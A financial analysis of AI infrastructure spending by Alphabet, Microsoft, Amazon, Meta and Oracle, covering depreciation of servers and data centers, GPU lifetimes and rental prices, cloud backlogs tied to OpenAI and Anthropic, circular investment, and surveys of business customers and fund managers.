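A $60,000 server with a useful life of six years lowers profit by $10,000 a year. (If the company expects to sell the server afterwards, it first subtracts the expected sale price from the cost.) This depreciation charge starts when the asset enters service, so a half-built data center doesn't reduce profit, even if the company has already paid the builders hundreds of millions of dollars.

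Depreciation doesn't reduce operating cash flow either. The cash flow statement starts from profit and adds depreciation back, because no cash leaves the company when it records the charge.

### One quarter at Alphabet

The table applies Alphabet's 65/35 split between equipment and data centers to all $51.4 billion the company spent in the quarter. The six-year life for servers and networking equipment is the one Alphabet gave on the earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes. The 20-year life for data centers is an assumption within Alphabet's own wide range. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

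| | Cost | Useful life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 33.4 | 6 years | 5.6 |
| Data centers | 18.0 | 20 years | 0.9 |
| Total | 51.4 | | 6.5 |

In the first full quarter after everything enters service, Alphabet would charge about $1.6 billion to profit, or 3% of what it paid.

The result depends mostly on how long the servers last. If they lasted four years, they would cost $8.4 billion a year instead of $5.6 billion. Halving the life of the data centers to ten years would add only $0.9 billion a year.

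### How the quarters pile up

Each quarter's purchases add their own depreciation to that of earlier purchases. The next table applies the same split and useful lives to Alphabet's last five quarters of capital spending, as listed by Rijo, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of purchase | Capital spending | Added to quarterly depreciation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 24.0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
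| October–December 2025 | 27.9 | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 35.7 | 1.12 | 2.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 44.9 | 1.41 | 4.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 51.4 | 1.62 | 5.8 |

If Alphabet had stopped buying at the end of September, its purchases from these five quarters would still cost it $5.8 billion a quarter for years. The $63–73 billion it expects to spend in the last quarter of 2026 would add $2.0–2.3 billion a quarter.

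Alphabet's actual depreciation has risen more slowly than this, from $5.6 billion in the September quarter of 2025 to $8.4 billion a year later, an increase of $2.8 billion. If each quarter's purchases had entered service in the following quarter, the first four rows of the table would have added $4.2 billion. Some of the difference comes from old servers that have reached the end of their six years and are fully depreciated. The rest probably comes from equipment and buildings that Alphabet has paid for but not yet put into service, so their depreciation is still to come.

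Depreciation also keeps rising long after spending levels off. If Alphabet spent $51.4 billion every quarter from now on, including $33.4 billion on servers, its server depreciation would rise for six years, until it reached $33.4 billion a quarter. The gap between profit and cash is large because spending is growing rapidly, and it narrows when that growth stops.

### The effect on profit so far

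Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in a year, about twice as fast as its revenue. Depreciation went from about 5.5% of revenue to 6.6%, based on Rijo's figures. The company includes depreciation of its technical infrastructure in the cost of revenues, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, so the increase took about one percentage point off its operating margin. Operating income still grew 30%. In the latest quarter Alphabet spent about $6.10 on property and equipment for each dollar of depreciation, up from $4.30 a year earlier, so most of the recent spending has not yet been deducted from its profit.

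Microsoft's operating income also kept growing, rising 21% to $45.9 billion in the same quarter while its revenue rose 19%, according to its *FY27 Q1* (2026).

The effect is easier to see at Meta, where the operating margin fell from 43% to 31% in the year to the June quarter of 2026 (Lair, 2026, *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*). Chief financial officer Susan Li blamed the growth in expenses on higher depreciation, the cost of operating data centers and payments for other companies' cloud services. Depreciation therefore explains only part of the fall, but the other two costs also come from the push for more computing power, and they reduce profit immediately.

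### How long each company expects a server to last

A few years ago, hyperscalers commonly assumed that a server would last three or four years. They now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an article on a website about company accounts. All five companies have lengthened the lives they assume for their servers, most more than once. Epoch AI gives the current figure for Microsoft. The last column of the table shows what $12 billion of servers would cost each company per year.

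| Company | Useful life of servers | Yearly depreciation on $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | $2.0 billion |
| Microsoft | 6 years | $2.0 billion |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | $2.2 billion |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | $2.0–2.4 billion |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | $2.0–2.4 billion |

In early 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long equipment would last, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological development, particularly in AI. It also took about $920 million of charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which significantly reduced its depreciation for 2025.

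Critics have taken this as proof that managers choose whatever useful life suits their profits. Cooper disagrees, because accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, and companies can have different plans for the same machine. A company short of electricity, for example, may replace working servers early with more efficient ones. Alphabet lists useful lives among the accounting estimates that could differ materially from actual results.

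### Burry's charge

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, accused the hyperscalers in late 2025 of overestimating how long their chips last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026), he argued that Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, so each generation loses its economic value sooner than the companies assume.

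Spread evenly over three years, Burry's $176 billion comes to about $59 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together earned $114.6 billion of operating income in the September quarter of 2026. If they bore the whole $59 billion, it would equal about 13% of their annual operating income at that quarter's rate, and their actual share would be smaller. But the estimate is a year old, and the companies have raised their spending plans several times since, so the same assumptions would give a larger number now.

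The word "fraud" is hard to defend because the companies publish the useful lives they assume, and investors can redo the calculation. Cooper adds that managers have a reason to be realistic. If the servers didn't last, they would later have to explain a loss or a higher depreciation charge, as Amazon had to. But even if Burry is wrong about the motive, he could still be right that the chips won't last as long as the companies assume.

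### Old chips still at work

The hardware lasts longer than six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model came out, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 at eight years. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. An infrastructure chief at Alphabet said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

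Those ages are counted from each chip model's launch, but cloud companies keep buying a model for several years afterward. A P100 installed in 2019 would have been seven years old when Google switched it off. The dates also mark when the last chips were retired, so the average chip was probably younger when it was retired.

Burry's supporters often cite Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 model, which recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Some commentators derived a failure rate of 9% a year from the interruptions caused by faulty GPUs and their memory. Zeoli objects that Meta was counting stopped jobs, most of which need only a restart, and prefers data on chip replacements. The operators of Delta, an American research supercomputer, replaced four of its 448 A100s over 895 days and two of its 608 H100s over 146 days, which is 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82%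 for the H100. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in under five months, so it is weak evidence of how those chips will fare in their fifth year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's data are a better test of endurance, because it ran 27,756 V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that better software also keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, replies that an old chip that still works doesn't prove the accounting is right, because the chip could be earning very little.

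### What an old chip earns

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what a chip earns. Zeoli collected hourly prices for renting one H100, including some *spot* prices, which customers pay without a long contract.

| Date | Price per hour | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | not given |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
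| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

The rents in the table supported Burry's charge when he made it. Rents had fallen steeply for two years, and contract rents were at their lowest. Contract rents then rose 38% in five months. In November 2026 Carmen Li, founder of Silicon Data, which publishes daily rental prices, said rents for certain older chips were still rising even as newer generations arrived.

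A six-year life was not too long for at least one chip, the A100, which came out in 2020. Amazon first charged $4.10 an hour for it, and it now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Electricity and data center space cost about $0.40 an hour, so the chip still brings in roughly three times what it costs to run. In August 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

Whether the H100 and its successors will do as well depends on how long the shortage of computing power lasts. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief at the time, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would be tight until at least the end of its fiscal year 2028. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, since customers will pay more for chips they expect to last. Duprey warns that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems could ease the shortage and weaken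 demand for older chips. The recovery in rents refutes the claim that old chips become worthless within three years, but those rents reflect a shortage.

### What an old chip would sell for

Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts, so resale prices can settle only part of the argument. Meta never sells its chips, so its shareholders would learn little from a resale price about what the chips earn inside the company.

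Lenders have to estimate how long GPUs will last, because they may end up owning them. Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does. These terms are shorter than the useful lives in the hyperscalers' accounts, but a careful lender would want to be repaid before the chips wore out anyway.

Another way to value an old chip is by the cost of buying the same computing power new. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew about 45% a year up to 2025. At that pace, a company could replace a three-year-old chip's performance for about a third of the chip's original price, while depreciating the chip over six years would leave half that price on the company's books. The comparison somewhat understates the old chip's value, because it already has a building and a power supply, whereas a new one may need different cooling.

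A gap like this doesn't force a company to record a loss. American rules require a write-down only if the undiscounted cash the equipment will bring in is less than its book value. Zeoli puts the full cost of an H100 bought in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After three years on a six-year depreciation schedule, its book value is $20,000. If the chip is busy 70% of the time and costs $0.40 an hour to run, any rent above about $1.50 an hour would recover that $20,000 over the next three years. Even the low rent of October 2025 would have met this test. Companies also usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable chips can make up for unprofitable ones.

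### Money that arrives early

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but thinks straight-line depreciation overstates profits for another reason. A chip earns the most when it is new, yet the depreciation charge is the same every year. The table follows the $40,000 H100, using actual spot rents for the first three years and an assumed $2.35 an hour after that. The front-loaded method divides the cost into 21 equal parts and charges six in the first year, five in the second and so on.

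| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Profit | Front-loaded charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

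Under the straight-line method, profit on the same chip falls by four-fifths as it ages. In a fleet with equal numbers of chips of every age, the lower profits on old chips would offset the higher profits on new ones. But when a fleet grows 50% a year, 61% of its chips are no more than two years old, and depreciation takes 31% of the cash the fleet brings in. If the fleet stopped growing, depreciation would take 40%. By this reckoning, growth alone adds about nine percentage points to the margin.

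The size of the effect depends heavily on the first row, which reflects the $8 rents of 2023. The rent for an H100 bought in October 2025 has risen since then. The front-loaded method is also imperfect, because it makes the chip look more profitable in its last year than in its second. But rents for both the A100 and the H100 are far below their initial levels, and straight-line depreciation doesn't reflect that decline.

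### If the lives turn out shorter

When a company shortens an asset's useful life, it leaves past profits unchanged and spreads the remaining cost over the years that are left. After three years, the $60,000 server still has $30,000 on the books. If the company then decides the server will last only four years in total, it must charge the whole $30,000 in the fourth year, three times the $10,000 it had planned. The total charge over the server's life is still $60,000, but too little of it was charged in the first three years, so profits looked too high in those years and are lower in the fourth.

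In the worked example, servers make up about 86% of the yearly depreciation charge. If the same share holds for all of Alphabet's assets, depreciating servers over four years instead of six from the start would have raised its depreciation in the latest quarter by about $3.6 billion and cut operating income by 9%. Over three years, the figures would be about $7.2 billion and 18%. These rough estimates are somewhat too high, because Alphabet would already have finished depreciating its older servers. Suddenly shortening the estimated life of its servers would reduce profit more in the first year than in either of these cases.

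Oracle has less room for such a mistake. Assuming it splits its spending between equipment and buildings as Alphabet does, which is a guess, its latest quarter of purchases alone will add depreciation equal to 4.6% of its quarterly revenue if its servers last six years, or 6.6% if they last four. For Alphabet, which spends far less relative to its revenue, the figure would rise from 1.3% to 1.8%.

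## Who pays for the computing power

Depreciation on the new data centers will keep rising for years, so the companies need revenue that rises with it. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle expect much of that revenue to come from cloud customers. Meta builds mainly for itself and has to earn its return from advertising and its own products.

### Cloud sales in the latest quarter

The four cloud companies sold about $118 billion of cloud services in their latest quarter, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and the last column is calculated. The figures for the three larger clouds come from Sean's *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (2026) and Oracle's from *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026).

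| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth in a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 13.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | about 34 | 48% | about 11 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 15.6 |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | 7.4 | 121% | 4.0 |

Microsoft publishes Azure's growth rate but not its revenue, so the $34 billion is an estimate. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts AWS's share of the cloud market at 26% and Microsoft's at 19%. If AWS's $46.0 billion is 26% of the total, the whole market is worth about $177 billion a quarter and Microsoft's share is about $34 billion. Synergy rounds its percentages, so the true figure could be from $32 billion to $35 billion.

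Google Cloud added the most revenue, but its total includes office software and TPU systems that customers buy outright. Google records the sale of a system once, whereas rented computing power brings in revenue every month, so some of the 103% may not repeat.

AWS grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years (Bishop, 2026). D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy told investors Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. That is about 570,000 chips a quarter. Microsoft and Alphabet said they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers signed up for it. Oracle kept its GPUs 97.9% busy and charged 20% more when customers renewed expiring contracts, so part of its growth comes from higher prices.

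The cloud businesses are also profitable. AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), and made up 63% of Amazon's total. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%, which means its operating income roughly tripled, to about $11 billion. These profits don't yet reflect the full depreciation on recent purchases.

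AWS's capital spending in the quarter was $1.11 for each dollar of its revenue. That spending can pay off over several years, but only if revenue keeps growing. The best evidence of whether it will is the contracts customers have already signed.

### How a contract becomes revenue

Suppose a customer signs a contract to rent $12 billion of computing power over four years, in a data center that will open in a year. The cloud company adds $12 billion to its backlog on the day of signing but records no revenue until the data center opens. It then records $3 billion of revenue a year, and the backlog falls by the same amount. If the data center opens a year late, the revenue also starts a year late.

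If the customer pays $2 billion of this in advance, the backlog stays at $12 billion, although only $10 billion in cash is still to come. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance.

Accounting rules define a measure of undelivered contracts called *remaining performance obligations*, while a company can define "backlog" as it likes. The two figures are often close. At CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, they were $132.5 billion and $132.3 billion at the end of September, according to Sean's *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (2026). Customers had already paid for $10.0 billion of that.

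| Company | Backlog, in billions of dollars | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 2.3 years left on average |
| Oracle | 664 | |
| AWS | about 578 | 6.1 years left on average |
| Google Cloud | 560.8 | just over 55% due within two years |

The four companies together have about $2.5 trillion of signed contracts. Microsoft's total covers everything it sells to businesses, including office software, which is partly why its contracts are so short.

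If 55% of Google Cloud's backlog becomes revenue within two years, its existing contracts alone will bring in about $154 billion a year, about 25% more than its current annual rate of $123 billion. Oracle's backlog equals more than eight years of the whole company's revenue at the latest rate, compared with about three years for AWS, and Oracle still has to build many of the data centers it needs to fulfill those contracts.

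A backlog is only as good as the customers behind it, and two of them account for a large part of these totals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent most of the computing power they use. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the world's signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has contracts totaling $70.9 billion.

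Oracle's roughly $300 billion on this list comes entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft in October 2025. Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft from November 2026 to May 2033, according to Herrera. Amazon has $248 billion in commitments from the two labs together. The table compares these contracts with each company's backlog, in billions of dollars.

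| Company | Contracts with the two labs | Backlog | Contracts as a share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300 | 664 | 45% |
| Microsoft | about 295 | 677 | 44% |
| Amazon | 248 | 578 | 43% |

The shares are rough, and more likely too high than too low. AIStockWire counts each contract at face value, or at its maximum if it sets only a ceiling, and the companies may already have delivered part of what the labs ordered. Still, Oracle's 45% is close to S&P's judgment that about half of Oracle's order book depends on OpenAI.

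The two labs also differ in how easily they could cancel their contracts. Anthropic had to publish the terms of its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It can't cancel $441.7 billion of them, and it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum whether or not it uses the computing power. However, it can end those three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. It can partly cancel another $218 billion. OpenAI is still private, and neither it nor its suppliers have disclosed whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

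The labs' own sales matter more to the cloud companies than the wording of the contracts, because a customer bound by contract is worth little if it can't pay.

### The labs' revenue and cash

The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI in billions of dollars. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is calculated from the Chinese article *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), which puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

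| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Costs for each dollar of revenue | $1.03 | about $2.35 |

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than power under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the bill for this short-term power at $5 billion. If that power had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have avoided the loss. It would also have shown a profit without $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

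Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the June quarter to 47% in the September quarter, when revenue was still twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

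Anthropic's obligations are far larger. By November, it had committed to spend about $900.9 billion. About half of that, an estimated $451.2 billion, is for data centers that Anthropic will lease itself, under leases that hadn't yet begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected payments for computing power outside the total disclosed at the start of that month. Anthropic plans to move work to the leased data centers from its expensive short-term rentals, so the companies that now rent it that capacity could lose the business.

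Williams, in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Spread evenly over ten years, the promised $900.9 billion is about $90 billion a year. If computing power takes half of Anthropic's revenue, the company needs $180 billion a year, compared with $68 billion at its latest quarterly rate. Both the ten-year period and the half share are guesses. Anthropic would reach $180 billion in less than nine months if its revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, or in two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

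### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped in the autumn. In December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's *annualized revenue* was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its recent pace. Sources at least partly blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

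An outside estimate also shows OpenAI's revenue growth slowing. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that annualized revenue rose 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24 but only 1.9% in the nearly eight weeks from October 2 to November 25. Its figure for late November, $56.25 billion, is higher than the Journal's.

Annualized revenue is an informal measure, and the labs calculate it differently. Anthropic includes sales of its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves them out. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to make the two comparable, which produced the figure of about $70 billion that circulated in September. A change of definition therefore explains part of the drop from $70 billion to $50 billion, but it doesn't explain the two flat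 months if OpenAI used the same definition throughout.

OpenAI also spends far more than it takes in. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to 虎嗅网. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6. But a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the rate OpenAI expects to use cash in 2027.

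OpenAI's long contracts are the harder problem, because they total $730.4 billion, almost 15 years of revenue at the current rate. However, more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, and the company told Forlini that annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the September quarter. Annualized advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, but that is only 6% of total revenue.

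Two months is a short time, and a better model could restart OpenAI's growth. Some of the customers who held back from OpenAI probably went to its rivals. Google's latest model has been gaining users, Forlini reports, and Anthropic has done well with businesses. If customers are switching, total demand for computing power may hardly fall, but revenue would shift from Oracle, which has by far the most at stake in OpenAI relative to its size, toward Google and Amazon.

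### Broader demand

Microsoft's Nadella told investors in October that he wanted a broad range of business customers. Selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" could produce a few quarters of growth, he said, but "that's not a business, as far as I'm concerned." Millward, in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), took this as criticism of other cloud companies.

An analysis of Microsoft's filings traced about 70% of its AI revenue to one customer, OpenAI, as *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported in August. Sales to other businesses are growing, though. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had 30 million paid users by the June quarter, up from 20 million three months earlier, and its daily users rose by nearly 50% in the September quarter.

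Amazon also has evidence of wider demand. The 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to AI models, according to Wallstreetcn. Amazon gave no dollar figure, and if the spending grew from a small base, it may still be small next to $46 billion. Jassy argues that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary storage and computing.

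AWS still depends partly on the labs, because Bedrock sells Anthropic's models among others. The money starts with customers. A bank that uses Claude pays Anthropic, which pays a cloud company, which pays for chips. If the bank buys through Bedrock, it pays AWS first. Either way, the spending will last only if customers like the bank find the models worth paying for.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

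Some of the labs' money comes from the companies that sell to them. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page on the AllMind website. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Fortune (2026) lists Google among Anthropic's backers, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

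Critics call this *circular investment*. If Microsoft invests $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic can use the money to pay its first Azure bills. Microsoft then records its own $5 billion as revenue, but doesn't count the investment as a cost, because it received shares in exchange. Nvidia's money can return less directly, when Anthropic pays Microsoft and Microsoft buys more Nvidia chips. That money adds to Microsoft's revenue and capital spending as well as to Nvidia's sales.

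This matters more when the supplier's own money could pay a larger share of the bill. Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion covers at most a sixth of the original $30 billion contract, and even with Nvidia's $10 billion the two companies could have paid for only half of it. Anthropic can now find the rest elsewhere, and most of what it pays its suppliers today comes from its customers. In the September quarter, its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs and was more than three times Microsoft's maximum investment.

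The criticism is stronger for OpenAI. Its revenue covered only about 43% of its costs in the quarter, so it has to pay for much of its computing power with investors' money. When a supplier provides that money, the supplier's sales to OpenAI are weaker evidence of demand from the public.

Circular investment also increases the potential losses. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would lose a large customer and its Anthropic shares would fall in value at the same time. Gains and losses on such shares already have a large effect on profits. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in 2025, and a year later Alphabet recorded a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its investments, mostly because of its stake in SpaceX, according to Gerut. Neither amount affected operating income or cash flow.

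### If a lab couldn't pay

If a cloud company's customer failed, the company would still have the chips and the building and could rent them to someone else, which would be fairly easy at present. CoreWeave told investors that it was largely sold out through 2027, and prices for its older chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter, as Thoelcke reports.

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, sees little near-term risk to the large cloud companies from their contracts with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He worries more about companies that mainly rent out computing power, which would be more exposed if the shortage eased because they borrow at high cost and need demand to stay strong.

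That is reassuring for Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, but only if the shortage lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the main reasons computing power is scarce. If one of them stopped paying because demand for AI had weakened, its suppliers would have to find new customers just as the price of computing power was falling. A lab that failed because its rivals had better models would do much less damage, since the rivals would need the chips.

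### Meta's return

Most of Meta's return on AI so far has come from showing people posts and ads that suit them better. Advertisers pay more for ads that are more likely to sell something, and people who see posts they like stay longer and see more ads.

Meta brought in about $13 billion more revenue in the September quarter than a year earlier. That increase is equivalent to $54 billion a year, compared with capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, and AI is unlikely to have produced all of it. Meta's operating profit fell 37%, but the cost of AI may not explain the whole fall, because Meta also set aside money for a legal penalty in New Mexico.

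Meta doesn't need outside customers to sign contracts for its computing power, and losing any single customer would reduce its revenue less than losing OpenAI would reduce the revenue of the companies that supply it. But Meta's shareholders have no list of orders to check its plans against, so they have to trust that better AI will keep raising advertising revenue or that new products will earn money of their own.

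The main new product is Muse, Meta's own AI model. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, but that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If serving one user cost $10 a month today, a tenfold improvement would cut that to $1, which a few ads might cover. Meta says Muse will then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", but hasn't said when that will be or how much revenue it means.

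Meta also buys computing power from others, and AIStockWire ranks it fourth among buyers, with $65.2 billion of contracts. That makes it one of the few large customers that could partly replace a lab as a tenant. But if advertising weakened, Meta's suppliers would be hurt too.

### What business customers plan to spend

PYMNTS tried to find out whether the businesses at the end of this chain intend to keep paying. In May, June and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion of annual revenue. It chose 60 companies from each of three groups:

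- goods companies, such as retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers
- services companies in healthcare, finance and insurance, and media and advertising
- technology companies in software, payments infrastructure and cybersecurity

Most of them were already customers of the companies doing the building. Of the 180, 68% used Google's Gemini models, 51% used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and 36% used Amazon's Bedrock. Half used at least two of the three, and only 16 used none. The 29% that used Meta's Llama models, which companies can download and run themselves, included some that also used the other services.

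Of the respondents, 73% expected their AI budget to rise over the next twelve months, and the other 27% expected it to stay the same.

The answers about returns are harder to interpret. In a PYMNTS survey, 96% of executives rated the return on their AI spending over the past year as positive, but only 19% said their AI investments were already delivering a return when asked when they would. At least three-quarters must therefore have called the return positive while still waiting for one.

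Both answers can be true of the same project. Suppose a company spends $10 million to install an AI system that saves it $5 million a year and costs $2 million a year to run. The system gained the company $3 million last year, so an executive could fairly call the return positive, but the company will need more than three years to recover its $10 million. Executives may also call a return positive because staff finish their work sooner, even if no saving appears in the accounts. Many of the executives were probably also judging spending they were responsible for.

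Most of the companies that already see a return are technology companies. About 34 companies, or 19% of the whole sample, said they see one. Roughly half of the 60 technology companies said so, or about 30, which leaves only about four of the 120 goods and services companies. Most of those 120 expected to wait at least three years, and most were raising their budgets anyway. The cloud companies are therefore counting on customers outside the technology industry to pay for years before those customers see a full return.

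That patience may well last, because large companies often wait several years for new computer systems to pay for themselves. But companies find it easier to be patient in a good year, and PYMNTS finished its survey before technology shares fell in the autumn and before OpenAI's growth slowed. An executive who planned a bigger budget in June may have faced a more skeptical finance department by November.

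The survey also covers only large American companies, leaving out small businesses, governments, consumers and the rest of the world. It has three groups of 60 companies each, which probably gives technology companies, the most enthusiastic buyers, more weight than they have in the economy. Even if the 180 companies were a random sample, the 73% figure would have a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points.

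The survey's largest gap is that PYMNTS reported companies' intentions but no amounts. A budget that rises by 2% counts the same as one that doubles, and a software company spending $500 million counts the same as a retailer spending $5 million. If nearly three-quarters of companies raised their budgets by 10%, they would add little to cloud revenue that is already growing by almost 60% a year. The survey suggests that large American customers are unlikely to cut spending suddenly, but it doesn't show whether they will spend enough to cover the labs' bills.

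## What investors expect

Business customers may be patient about returns, but investors in the hyperscalers have become less so. In Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers, just over half of respondents in November 2026 expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from fewer than a third in October.

### The November survey

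The bank surveyed 169 managers, who together invest $461 billion, from November 6 to 12, according to Bloomberg. The survey matters as a sample of professional opinion, because the managers invest too little to move the hyperscalers' shares far by their own trading. Their combined $461 billion is about what the five companies spend on property and equipment in six months.

Besides the 52% who expected a cut, a record 38% thought companies were investing too much, John (2026) reported for Reuters. Bloomberg describes the 38% as a net figure, the share of managers who say companies invest too much minus the share who say too little. In the bank's November 2025 survey, the net figure was 20%, the first positive result in two decades, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2026 it was about 35%, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026).

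Of the managers surveyed, 42% wanted companies to use their cash to strengthen their balance sheets, 33% to return it to shareholders and only 16% to increase capital spending, according to Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026). The 16% was the lowest share since May 2020, early in the pandemic. The survey asked about companies in general, but Michael Hartnett, the strategist who leads it, took the answers as a call to pause AI spending. That seems a fair reading, since no other industry has raised its capital spending on a similar scale.

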